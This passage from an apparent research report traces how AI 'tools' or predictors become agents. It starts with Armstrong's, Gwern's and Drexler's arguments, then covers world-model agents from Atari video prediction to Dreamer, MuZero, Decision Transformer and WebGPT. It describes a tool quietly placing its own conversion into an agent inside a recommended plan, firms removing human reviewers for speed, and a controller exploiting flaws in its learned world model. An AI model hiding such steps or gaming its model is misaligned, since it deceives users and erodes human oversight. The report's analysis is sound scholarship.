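Stuart Armstrong also made a shorter argument in the post *Tools want to become agents*. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, one of those resources is the tool itself, which may be the most capable planner its owner has. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step could be hidden in the plan. For example, following the plan could lead people to copy the software into another system, or to always consult the tool and follow its advice.

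If the courier firm asked a consultant how to speed up deliveries, the consultant might well suggest letting the routing program direct the vans without a dispatcher. A capable program could make the same suggestion for the same reason, without any hidden motive.

A tool can recommend creating an agent and then stop. This is a problem for the commenters who replied that a tool is passive, and that an instruction to do one finite thing and stop rules out creating an agent that never stops. A better reply is that the tool in Armstrong's argument already does much of what an agent does. As a commenter on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* put it, a system that predicts the consequences of each possible answer and picks the best is "a full-blown consequentialist agent". A system that compares plans written in ordinary language could recommend its own conversion into an agent,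 but a weather model couldn't, because it doesn't choose among answers, and neither could Google Maps, because it compares only routes.

Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* attributes to Yudkowsky the broader argument that picking the few correct beliefs out of many possible ones is already optimisation with a goal. That use of "goal" is too broad for this report. Fitting a line to data minimises an error, but the fitted line does not select anything for its effect on the world. Scientist AI, a later proposal for a predictor that stays non-agentic, depends on keeping error minimisation separate from optimisation for effects on the world.

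Armstrong's argument implies that when people ask capable planning systems how to get something done, the systems will often recommend handing more of the work to AI. It leaves open whether people will follow that recommendation. One commenter asked how anyone would stop users from making a tool more agentic when each small step seemed like a good idea at the time.

### The cost of keeping a human reviewer

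Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay with later revisions. The first part of the case is economic and uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the total time.

Suppose a trading program needs one second to reach a decision and a human reviewer needs another second to approve it. Even an infinitely fast program could only double the rate of decisions. The gain from removing the reviewer, by contrast, keeps growing as the program improves:

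| Program's time | Total with reviewer | Total without reviewer | Speed-up from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | 1 second | 2 times |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 11 times |
| 0.01 seconds | 1.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 101 times |

A firm might therefore accept an agent that makes somewhat worse decisions than the human and program together. In some fields, the agent alone would decide at least as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

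Gwern also disputes that users would be content with advice. People who ask Google Maps for a route want to reach their destination, preferably without driving. YouTube similarly moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to choosing videos with reinforcement learning.

The calculation in the table applies only when somebody must approve every decision before the next can begin. A reviewer who checks a sample, or approves a hundred decisions at once, takes much less time. Review time also matters little when the rest of the process is slow. If a drug trial takes two years, an afternoon spent reviewing its design delays the result by a fraction of a per cent. So the argument implies early conversion for trading, advertising and recommendations, but allows for long delays in medicine. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change, but expects the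 pressure to persist.

### Do agents make better predictors?

The second part of Gwern's essay argues that acting also makes a system better at prediction, because the system can choose what to learn from. Suppose someone wants to find the heaviest parcel a delivery drone can lift, to the nearest gram, and the limit is below a kilogram. A system that picks each test weight based on the last result can halve the range every time and needs about 10 tests. Testing weights in random order would take about 670 on average. Similarly, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need.

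Gwern extends the point to choices inside the system, such as which parts of an input to examine, how much computation to use on a question, and which training examples to study. These choices improve predictions, but they don't by themselves make an agent. A network that focuses on one corner of a photograph changes nothing outside the computer. Experiments do change the world, and they can supply data that no archive contains, such as the results of sending vans along the coast road in fog.

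Karnofsky had already answered part of this in 2012. His answer was that a tool can treat its data as fixed, identify which further data would help, and let people collect it. That preserves most of the benefit when experiments are few and slow. When there are thousands a day, human review again limits the speed, and the argument reduces to the economic one. Karnofsky also allowed that people might gradually stop reviewing requests for data once the process had proved reliable, which would be a step towards turning the tool into an agent.

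Gwern's most general claim is that agents can do whatever tools can. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is as good as a tool, and it can act when acting helps. The essay calls this a "trivial proof". In symbols, if T is the set of all possible tools, A is the larger set of all possible agents, and V measures performance, then

max V over A ≥ max V over T

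because a maximum cannot fall when the set grows. That much is true, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers have to train the system they use.

Training a predictor to act as an agent may not produce the best agent, and it can make the predictor worse. In AlphaGo, the RL-trained copy of the predictor guided the search less well than the original, so DeepMind kept the original for that job. A developer with a fixed budget may do better to put all of it into prediction.

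The agent must also learn when not to act, which requires either trying the bad actions or predicting their results accurately. Gwern says the agent needs enough data, and a future long enough for the benefits of exploring to make up for the losses. Rare disasters make these conditions hard to meet. Suppose an action normally gains 1 but once in 10,000 times loses 20,000, for an average loss of about 1 each time. An agent that tries it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing the large loss, in which case it will conclude that the action is good. A human reviewer might recognize the risk, but a reviewer who approves everything would not help.

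The comparison also depends on whose losses V includes. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, placed millions of unintended orders and lost more than $400 million in under an hour. The firm bore most of that loss. When outsiders bear the losses, an owner can have reason to use an agent that is better for the owner but worse for everyone else. Gwern's economic prediction could therefore come true even where agents are not better overall. Evidence against the prediction would be a competitive market where agents had not replaced tools many years after reliable agents became available.

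### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that discussions of advanced AI had wrongly modeled it as a single agent with its own goals. He argued that AI development was producing services, meaning systems that perform particular tasks, such as translating a document, with limited resources and time. Under what he called "comprehensive AI services", these systems would eventually perform every task people wanted done, including developing new services.

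Drexler's proposal answers one of the objections Karnofsky faced in 2012, that powerful AI would have to rewrite itself and would become an agent in the process. Drexler argued that AI could speed up AI development without any system improving itself. One service might propose network designs, another train them and a third test the results, while people decided what to build. He counted agents among these services, such as one that books a trip or drives a van, but each would have a bounded job. In his view, nobody would need an agent with an open-ended goal to get the benefits of AI.

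The usual objection is that people will combine the services. The courier firm might buy three narrow services, one that forecasts traffic, one that plans routes and one that sends instructions to vans. Once a program passes the forecast to the planner and the plan to the vans, then repeats with fresh traffic data, the combination is an agent. That program is the same few lines of scaffold that Tallinn had in mind, and if one of the services writes software, it can write them.

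Drexler could reply that the combined system is still bounded, since it delivers parcels and has no reason to do anything else. That answer is reasonable for a courier but weaker for an instruction such as "increase this company's profits", which has no natural end and could draw on every available service. Limits on the individual services do not carry over to the combined system unless whoever combines them adds further limits, and Gwern's argument about reviewers gives firms a reason to leave some of those out.

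Under Drexler's model, specialised systems will cover most tasks before any single general agent does, and people will assign the work and combine the results. If the objection is right, code will take over combining the results as soon as the systems are reliable enough, and people will hand over longer tasks in full.

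## Learned world models inside planners and RL agents, 2015 to 2023

While Karnofsky, Gwern and others debated whether anyone would turn a capable predictor into an agent, several research groups were trying to do it and finding it difficult. They wanted a program to learn how a video game responds to the player's buttons, then use that knowledge to play. By July 2015, a model could predict some Atari games several seconds ahead. It took until November 2019 for an agent that planned with a learned model to match the best Atari agents built in other ways. The groups had been aiming for control from the start, so caution cannot explain the delay.

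### Predicting Atari games 100 steps ahead

In *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (2015), Oh, Guo and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained neural networks to predict the next frame of a game from the recent frames and the player's action. To predict further ahead, they fed each predicted frame back into the network as input. For each game, they trained on about 500,000 frames of play by a copy of DQN, DeepMind's Atari program. They made it choose a random action 30% of the time, so the recordings also showed the results of moves that a good player would avoid.

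The predictions looked realistic for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game, or about 2 to 33 seconds of play at 15 steps a second. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the networks correctly predicted that the player's character would leave the top of the screen at step 257 and reappear at the bottom. They predicted small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders, less accurately. A missing bullet changes only a few pixels, so it barely raises the training error, even though it can decide whether the player survives.

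Oh and colleagues tested whether the predictions were useful for control. They gave a trained DQN player predicted frames instead of real ones, restarting the predictions from real frames at regular intervals. When each run of predictions lasted only a few steps, the player's scores were close to normal in all five games. With runs of 100 steps, it still did much better than random play in three of them.

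The predictor also chose some of the actions. A learning program has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, and DQN picked these at random. The new version predicted the next frame for every possible action and picked the action whose predicted frame looked least like recent ones. In Freeway, it earned its first point after 86 steps, compared with 460,000 for random exploration. The average score in Qbert rose from 3,876 to 8,238, while scores in the other four games changed by about 10% at most.

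If guiding exploration counts as driving an agent, there was no lag before the first demonstration. But DQN still decided how to score points, and the predictor could not have replaced it because it predicted pictures, not rewards. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) reports that another group added reward prediction in 2016 but did not use the model to train a player. A 2018 survey of research on these games still found "no clear demonstration of successful planning with a learned model".

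### Compounding errors and the cost of pixels

When a model predicts many steps ahead, its errors compound because each prediction builds on the one before. In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, a network placed a character a pixel or two from its true position in a corridor. When the player pressed "up", the real character had reached a crossroads and turned, but the predicted character was still between two walls and kept moving right. Within a few steps, the predicted frames were completely different from the real ones.

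Suppose the error in a character's predicted position starts at one pixel and grows by 10% with each step. It reaches 2.6 pixels after 10 steps, 11 pixels after 25 and 117 pixels after 50, on a screen 160 pixels wide. Halving the initial error would delay each of these errors by only about seven steps, or half a second of play. Errors don't always grow this fast, but where they do, even a much more accurate model can predict only a little further ahead.

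Planning adds to the problem of model error, because the action sequence with the highest predicted reward may be one whose reward the model overestimates.

Predicting whole pictures also takes a lot of computation. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 100,800 numbers. A planner that compares 1,000 action sequences of 12 steps each must predict 12,000 frames, or 1.2 billion numbers, before it makes a move. If the model described each moment with 32 numbers, the same comparison would need only 384,000.

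### Training a policy inside predicted video

Kaiser and colleagues still predicted images but kept the predictions short. Their system, SimPLe, trains a policy inside the video model, so it does not need to predict frames while it plays. In each round, it plays the real game for 6,400 steps, improves the model using the new recordings, and then trains the policy by RL in simulated games. Training uses about 100,000 real steps (just under two hours of play) and 15 million simulated ones.

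Each imagined game starts from a randomly chosen moment of real play and usually lasts 50 steps, which leaves errors little time to grow. SimPLe adds an estimate of later rewards at the last step. Results were slightly worse with imagined games of 100 steps, and in the game Seaquest they were much worse with 1,000 steps and no random starting points. During training, the researchers also replaced some of the model's real input frames with its own predictions, so that it learned to continue from slightly wrong frames.

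With two hours of play, SimPLe beat Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, in almost all of 26 games. After other researchers tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, each program did better in half of the games. SimPLe's lead over PPO, another standard RL method, disappeared once both had 500,000 steps of real play, and its final scores were generally below those of the best "model-free" methods, which learn without a world model. 44 months after Oh and colleagues' paper, a video predictor could train a reasonable Atari player, but it was competitive only when real play was scarce.

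### How a policy exploited its world model

A year before SimPLe, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had trained an agent without predicting pictures at all. Their 2018 paper, *World Models*, which has the same title as the 2026 survey, describes an agent with three parts:

- A vision network compresses each frame into a code of 32 numbers, from which it can roughly redraw the frame.
- A memory network takes the current code and the action, and predicts a probability distribution for the next code.
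- A controller computes the next action as a weighted sum of the code and the memory network's internal state.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving in a simple racing game and used them to train a vision network and a memory network, without any information about the score. Together these two networks were a pure predictor. To turn it into an agent, the researchers added a controller, which had only 867 of the system's 4.8 million parameters. They fitted the controller by an evolutionary method, which tries many sets of weights and bases the next attempts on those that scored best. The agent averaged 906 points, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The best previously reported average was 838. Without the memory network, the agent averaged 632 and ran off the track on sharp corners.

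The controller practised in the real environment for the racing game, but only in imagined games for a second experiment. That task came from the shooting game Doom, and the player had to dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The memory network also learned to predict when the player would die, so that imagined games could end. The resulting policy survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game, compared with a best score of 820 on the public leaderboard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the first paper to make such training work at scale from pixels. The paper came 28 years after Schmidhuber's first controllers with learned models.

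In early attempts, the controller found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing during some games, and others that made fireballs vanish as they started to form. These tricks worked only in the imagined game, because the movements led the memory network into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions were wrong. *World Models* suggests that this weakness may be why earlier researchers, including Oh and colleagues, had not fully replaced the real game with their models.

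Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imagined game less predictable. They adjusted its "temperature", which sets how much randomness the program uses when it samples the next code from the predicted distribution. They trained a controller at each setting and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the imagined game | Average steps survived in the real game |
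|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that acted at random survived for 210 steps. At the lowest temperature, where the imagined game was least random, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it got an almost perfect score without learning to dodge. Raising the temperature made tricks that exploited the imagined game unreliable, but raising it too far made the game too hard to learn from. Scores in the imagined game fell as the temperature rose, so the researchers could find the best setting only by testing in the real game.

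### PlaNet's latent dynamics model

A latent state is a compressed description of a situation, like the codes in *World Models*. In November 2018, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, presented PlaNet, which plans entirely with such states. Ha was one of its developers. Its latent dynamics model works as follows, where a is an action, o an image and r a reward:

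```
h_t = f(h_(t-1), s_(t-1), a_(t-1))    update the memory
s_t ~ p(s_t | h_t)                    guess the rest of the state
s_t ~ q(s_t | h_t, o_t)               use this instead if there is an image
o_t ~ p(o_t | h_t, s_t)               predict the image
r_t ~ p(r_t | h_t, s_t)               predict the reward
```

The state has two parts because the model has to retain information and allow for chance. If a ball rolls behind a wall and may come out on either side, the memory h records that the ball is there, and the sampled part s represents the side on which it emerges. Hafner and colleagues found that the model needed both parts. It could not represent several possible futures with the memory alone, and the planner could easily exploit its mistakes, while a model with only the sampled part had trouble retaining information over many steps.

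To train the model, the program compares its predictions with recorded play and reduces the loss

−ln p(o | h, s) − ln p(r | h, s) + KL(q ‖ p)

at each step. The first two terms are small when the model gives a high probability to the real image and reward. The last measures how far the guess made without the image differs from the one made with it. Reducing it teaches the model to predict the next state without looking, which it has to do when it imagines the future.

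PlaNet then chooses each action by a repeated search:

1. Sample many candidate action sequences at random.
2. Use the model to predict the latent states that would follow each sequence, and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the best sequences and sample new candidates close to them.
4. After several rounds, take the first action of the average of the best sequences.
5. Observe the result and plan again from the beginning.

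PlaNet plans without generating images, so it could compare thousands of action sequences before each action. On six simulated control tasks, including making a two-legged figure walk, it beat A3C, a model-free method, with about 200 times less experience and similar computing time. It came close to D4PG, a stronger method, and sometimes beat it. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) later compared PlaNet with several other designs, but used less planning because the other models were too slow for PlaNet's original settings.

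PlaNet was therefore competitive on simulated control 40 months after Oh and colleagues' paper, though on different tasks. Its model is still in use. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts it to predict whether a trained agent would fail in a given situation, so engineers can look for failures without running the real environment each time.

### Dreamer and imagination training

PlaNet had to search again before every action. Dreamer, which Hafner and three colleagues published in December 2019, uses the same kind of model but trains a policy inside it, so the agent can act without searching. The first version handled only tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a simulated limb. A second version surpassed human performance on Atari in October 2020. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, presented Dreamer 3, which trains as follows:

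1. Play in the real environment with the current policy and store the experience.
2. Train the world model on stored sequences.
3. Take moments from those sequences as starting points, and convert them to latent states.
4. From each starting point, let the policy choose an action and the model predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. Repeat this for 15 steps.
5. Use a critic, a network that estimates future reward, to account for everything after the last imagined step.
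6. Train the critic to match the resulting totals.
7. Make an action more likely if its total was higher than the critic expected, and less likely if it was lower.
8. Return to step 1.

Starting from the end of the imagined sequence and working backwards, the program computes the total for each step as

R_t = r_t + 0.997 · c_t · (0.05 · v_t + 0.95 · R_(t+1))

where r_t is the predicted reward, c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and v_t is the critic's estimate. The total therefore relies mostly on the imagined rewards within the 15 steps and on the critic for the rest. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, about 96% of their discounted value would lie beyond the fifteenth step. This is how Dreamer can pursue distant goals with a model that is accurate only for a short time.

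The loop closely resembles Sutton's Dyna from 1990, with networks in place of tables. The main advance between the second and third versions was in reliability, since earlier world models needed different settings for different kinds of task. In one game a good move might earn 1 point and in another 1,000, and a network that learns well from one scale may fail on the other. Dreamer 3 therefore predicts a compressed version of large numbers,

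symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.7 and 1,000 into 6.9. With this and similar changes, it outperformed many specialised methods on more than 150 tasks without any change of settings. Much of the delay before world models became widely useful was due to practical problems of this kind, on top of the difficulty of prediction itself.

The best-known test was to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player starts with nothing and has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and then dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Dreamer 3 received a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items along the way. It was the first program to find diamonds without human recordings or a specially designed series of easier tasks. The test simplified the controls, though, for example by making crafting an item a single action.

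All ten Dreamer 3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, each using one graphics processor for nine days. None of the programs they compared with Dreamer 3 found any. This was a first demonstration of the skill, but Dreamer 3 was still far from reliable. By the end of training, it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

The researchers also tested which training signals Dreamer depended on. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the image signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state. Blocking the image signal hurt performance much more, so most of Dreamer's performance rested on learning to predict what the agent will observe, an objective that involves no goal. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future versions could first learn from video without any rewards. If that works, one predictor could serve many agents,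 and most of the training would be complete before anyone chose a goal.

However, the experiment does not show that any video predictor would do as well. Even when reward had no influence on the latent state, the agent still used rewards to train the policy that collected the world model's training data. As the agent got better at Minecraft, it recorded more mines and iron tools. A predictor trained on a fixed set of videos does not receive new data as the agent improves.

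### MuZero, a model with no picture of the world

DeepMind took a different approach in November 2019. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) present in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, extended AlphaZero's tree search to environments whose rules the program does not know. It consists of three functions, which DeepMind trained together:

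```
s_0      = h(o_1, ..., o_t)     representation
r_k, s_k = g(s_(k-1), a_k)      dynamics
p_k, v_k = f(s_k)               prediction
```

The representation function h turns the recent observations into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. Given a hidden state and a possible action, the dynamics function g outputs the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f outputs a policy p (a probability for each action) and a value v, which estimates the future reward or the winner.

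The search works much as it does in AlphaGo, except that the tree consists of hidden states instead of board positions. It starts from the hidden state that h computes for the current board or screen. When it reaches an untried action, it uses g to compute the reward and the next hidden state, then f to estimate the policy and value there. After 800 rounds of search in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero chooses an action based on how often the search tried each one.

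AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out each new position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero needs only a list of the legal moves in the current position. Its search tree may include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, but the network quickly learns to give illegal moves a low probability and to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

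To train the functions, the program takes a moment from a recorded game, applies g to the next five actions that the agent actually took, and compares the predictions with what happened. The loss is

Σ [ l_r(u_(t+k), r_k) + l_v(z_(t+k), v_k) + l_p(π_(t+k), p_k) ] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 5. Each l measures the difference between a target and a prediction:

- The reward target u is the reward the agent actually received.
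- The value target z is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows.
- The policy target π is the share of the search that went to each action.

The last term discourages large weights θ. No term compares a predicted image or board with the real one.

The hidden state therefore doesn't have to describe the world. Researchers call such a model "value-equivalent" if planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment. A value-equivalent model for the courier firm would only have to predict how each turn would affect the delivery, not where a van will be or whether a lorry will overturn.

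On 57 Atari games, MuZero set new records both with a very large amount of play and with a smaller amount. In the scores below, 0% is the level of random play and 100% that of a human tester:

| Program | Median score | Frames of play per game |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2,041% | 20 billion |
| R2D2 | 1,921% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731% | 200 million |
| LASER | 431% | 200 million |

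R2D2 and LASER were the best earlier programs, and neither used a world model. MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game by searching old positions again with the latest network, which provides better training targets.

MuZero also beat SimPLe in all 36 games with reported SimPLe scores, often by a factor of more than a hundred. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero scored 243,401 and SimPLe scored 1,480. But SimPLe learned from about 400,000 frames, and MuZero from about 50,000 times as many, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. The scores therefore do not show which program learns more from the same amount of experience.

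MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, although AlphaZero had the exact rules. MuZero's learned model of Go was accurate enough that its play kept improving when each search took 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search at playing time helped only a little and stopped helping after about 100 rounds. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the Atari model was less accurate. The policy already played well without a deeper search, so in Atari the search was useful mainly for producing training targets.

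Competitive use on Atari thus came 52 months after Oh and colleagues' predictor, but MuZero was not converted from that predictor or any other. Its model learned from the start to predict rewards, values and the choices of its own search, so it never had a non-agentic stage in which it could have been released as a harmless video predictor. World Models is a much clearer case of conversion, since its predictor was complete before the controller existed. PlaNet and Dreamer fall in between. They learned mainly by predicting images, but they also predicted rewards and trained on data the agent collected.

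MuZero's approach avoids using model capacity on irrelevant details, but it may give the model little to learn from when rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points come only after a long series of correct moves, MuZero scored zero. Dreamer 3, which learns from every image, scored 1,852 with 200 million frames. However, PPO, which has no world model, scored 2,368 in the same comparison, so an agent can make progress in that game without predicting images.

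### What MuZero's model can and cannot predict

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model had learned how its environment works. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then gave each model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total from the real environment.

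Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate, but errors grew with the length of the sequence, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. Errors were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies the same agents learned later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because the search may find a better way of acting that the model evaluates incorrectly.

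Jinke He and colleagues then examined planning directly. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network's estimates with the results of random play inside the model. They also ran a version of the search that treated all actions alike instead of using the policy to favor some. This search worked with the true rules, but with MuZero's learned model it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and did much worse than with the true rules in the pole task.

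The search did better in all three tasks when it followed the policy's preferences. The policy speeds up the search, as in AlphaGo, but in MuZero it also keeps the search to actions whose outcomes the model can predict accurately. Still, planning with the learned model improved on the policy only modestly in the pole and spacecraft tasks, and not at all in Breakout. He et al. suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by improving how it represents values and policies, and less by letting it look ahead.

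These are small tasks, and the planning tests left out the value network, which MuZero normally relies on. The results don't contradict MuZero's scores, because an agent can play very well with a model that is accurate only for the way it usually plays. Such a model can also be enough for a narrow job outside games. He et al. cite a 2022 paper that applied MuZero to video compression.

A MuZero model would be much harder to reuse for a different goal than a PlaNet model, because it learned to predict one kind of reward. The PlaNet paper points out that a model of how the environment behaves need not depend on any particular task. Either model would still need data about the actions that the new goal requires, which the agent rarely took while pursuing the old one. SimPLe, PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero all get such data by repeatedly returning to the real environment as the agent improves. That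 is easy in a video game, where a bad action does no harm and a program can play years' worth of games in a few hours, but slow and expensive with a robot or a delivery van.

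## Sequence predictors made to act by conditioning and prompting, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, other researchers found a way to get actions from a predictor without continuing to collect new data as the agent improved. They used models that learn only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next move in a recorded game or the next word in a text. They gave the model the start of a sequence in which somebody succeeds, then carried out the actions it predicted next. Researchers call this conditioning, or prompting when the sequence is text.

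### Asking for a high score

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, June 2021) trained the network design of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, on recorded play instead of text. It represented each moment of play as three items in order: the "return-to-go" (the total reward from that moment to the end), the state, and the action. Because the recordings are complete, every return-to-go can be calculated before training starts. The model learns to predict each action from the items before it.

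Suppose the courier firm gives a van three parcels a day and scores a point for each one that arrives on time. Ten days in its records ended with three points, and on nine of them the driver set off by the motorway. Twenty days ended with one point, and on fifteen of those the driver set off through town. At the depot, with a return-to-go of 3, an accurate model predicts the motorway with a probability of 90%. With a return-to-go of 1, it predicts the road through town with a probability of 75%. This loop turns the model into an agent:

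```
wanted = 3
while parcels_left():
    place  = read_position()
    action = predict(history, wanted, place)
    points = drive(action)
    history += [wanted, place, action]
    wanted  -= points
```

A good day might go like this:

| Parcel | Points wanted | Position | Predicted action | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Depot | Motorway | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | First customer | Coast road | 1 |
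| 3 | 1 | Second customer | Through town | 1 |

If the second parcel is late, the loop's target will still be two points when only one parcel remains. No recorded day contains that combination, so the model's prediction will be little better than a guess.

Chen and colleagues compared their system with CQL, a strong RL method for learning from recordings, and with a copy of their own network that imitated the recorded players without any return-to-go. For the Atari games, they used only 1% of the experience that a DQN agent had collected. A score of 100 is the level of a professional player in the games, and of an expert policy in the walking and running tasks:

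| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Simulated walking and running (average) | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |

Decision Transformer was competitive when first demonstrated, though it failed badly at Qbert. Part of its success came from imitating the better recordings. When Chen and colleagues trained a plain imitator on only the best part of the data, it often did about as well, as long as there was plenty of data. But Decision Transformer could sometimes do better than anything it had seen. For example, after training on random walks through a small network of points, it produced the shortest routes.

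It does this less reliably on harder tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names "trajectory stitching", or joining the good beginning of one recording to the good end of another, as the method's central limitation. If no van at the depot ever earned three points in a day, a model asked for three points has no example to follow, even if the records contain all the parts of a perfect day.

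*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) traces the idea to a 2019 proposal by Schmidhuber, and describes a similar system from 2021, the Trajectory Transformer, which searches among several predicted continuations before it acts. Diffuser, which researchers at Berkeley and MIT published in 2022, took the same approach with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in small steps until the result resembles a recorded sequence of states and actions. At each step, a separate predictor of total reward adjusts the plan to raise its predicted reward. The program carries out the first action and then generates a new plan.

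### When the high score was luck

Conditioning on a good result can lead to bad choices when outcomes depend partly on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a gambling game that has three options. The safe choice always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. A second gamble never pays exactly 1. In the recorded games, players chose each option equally often.

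A model conditioned on a return of 1 predicts what a player who ended up with 1 had probably chosen. By Bayes' rule,

P(choice | return = 1) ∝ P(return = 1 | choice) · P(choice)

which gives 1 × 1/3 for the safe choice and 1/2 × 1/3 for the first gamble. The model therefore plays safe two-thirds of the time and gambles one-third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, when it could have had 1 every time. More data would not help, because the prediction is already correct. A third of the players who won 1 really had gambled, and the ones who lost 6 are missing from the comparison.

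The predictor in the card game from Douglas and colleagues undervalued a diamond opening for a related reason, the recorded players' own later mistakes.

To fix this, Paster and colleagues sort the recordings into groups so that knowing a recording's group does not help predict how the environment will respond. In the gambling game, each group would hold the recordings with one particular choice. The model then learns to act given the group's average return, which includes the unlucky players. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, this method scored 0.99 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.80 for ordinary conditioning and 0.61 for CQL. In the puzzle game 2048, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for ordinary conditioning and 0.70 for CQL. So ordinary conditioning can beat a good RL method in a game with some luck, but not reliably. The problem had not shown up in the usual tests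 because Atari games and simulated walking involve almost no chance, unlike driving and conversation, which involve a lot.

### How a prompt calls up goal-directed behaviour

Language models learn from text that often describes how people try to achieve goals. Recipes and repair manuals list the steps towards a result. Programmers post the commands they typed and the errors they got, and people on forums describe which fixes failed and which worked. To predict such text well, a model has to learn which actions people take to achieve which goals.

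A prompt can use a language model's knowledge to produce steps towards a goal. After "To wipe up the spill, I would first", a likely continuation is "find a sponge". The prompt states the goal and the model supplies a probable next action, with no reward involved. If the first few words are changed, the same weights will produce steps towards a different goal. The "simulators" view of language models develops this observation further.

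Prompting a language model for an expert's plan resembles conditioning the Decision Transformer on a high return, but it is less exact because few writers label their work with a score. The training text also describes what people can do, which may not match what the program or robot carrying out the plan can do.

### GPT-3 and the command line

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. According to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. In June, OpenAI began offering access through an online service. One of its launch examples turned plain English into shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

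A commenter in a later online discussion recalled that someone connected GPT-3 to a command line that same month and tried to make it run by itself. If so, the lag to a first demonstration was a few weeks, but the commenter provided no program or results. A simpler program survives, *gptcmd* by a programmer called atc0m, though its date is unclear. It lets a user describe a task and returns a command that GPT-3 has written. This makes it a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and a few more lines of code would make it an agent.

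### WebGPT

The evidence is much better for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browses the web to answer questions. It appeared in December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The program writes a summary of the question, the visible part of the current page and a few other details.
2. The model outputs a command, such as a search, a click on a link, a scroll or a quotation to save.
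3. The program runs the command and writes a new summary. The model keeps no other memory of earlier steps.
4. When the model ends the search or reaches a limit, it writes an answer from the saved quotations.

Nakano and colleagues judged that GPT-3 could not use the browser without further training, because it did not know the format of the commands. They collected about 6,000 examples of people using it and trained the model to predict each person's next command, so the training objective was still prediction. They also asked people to compare pairs of answers, and used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest predicted preference.

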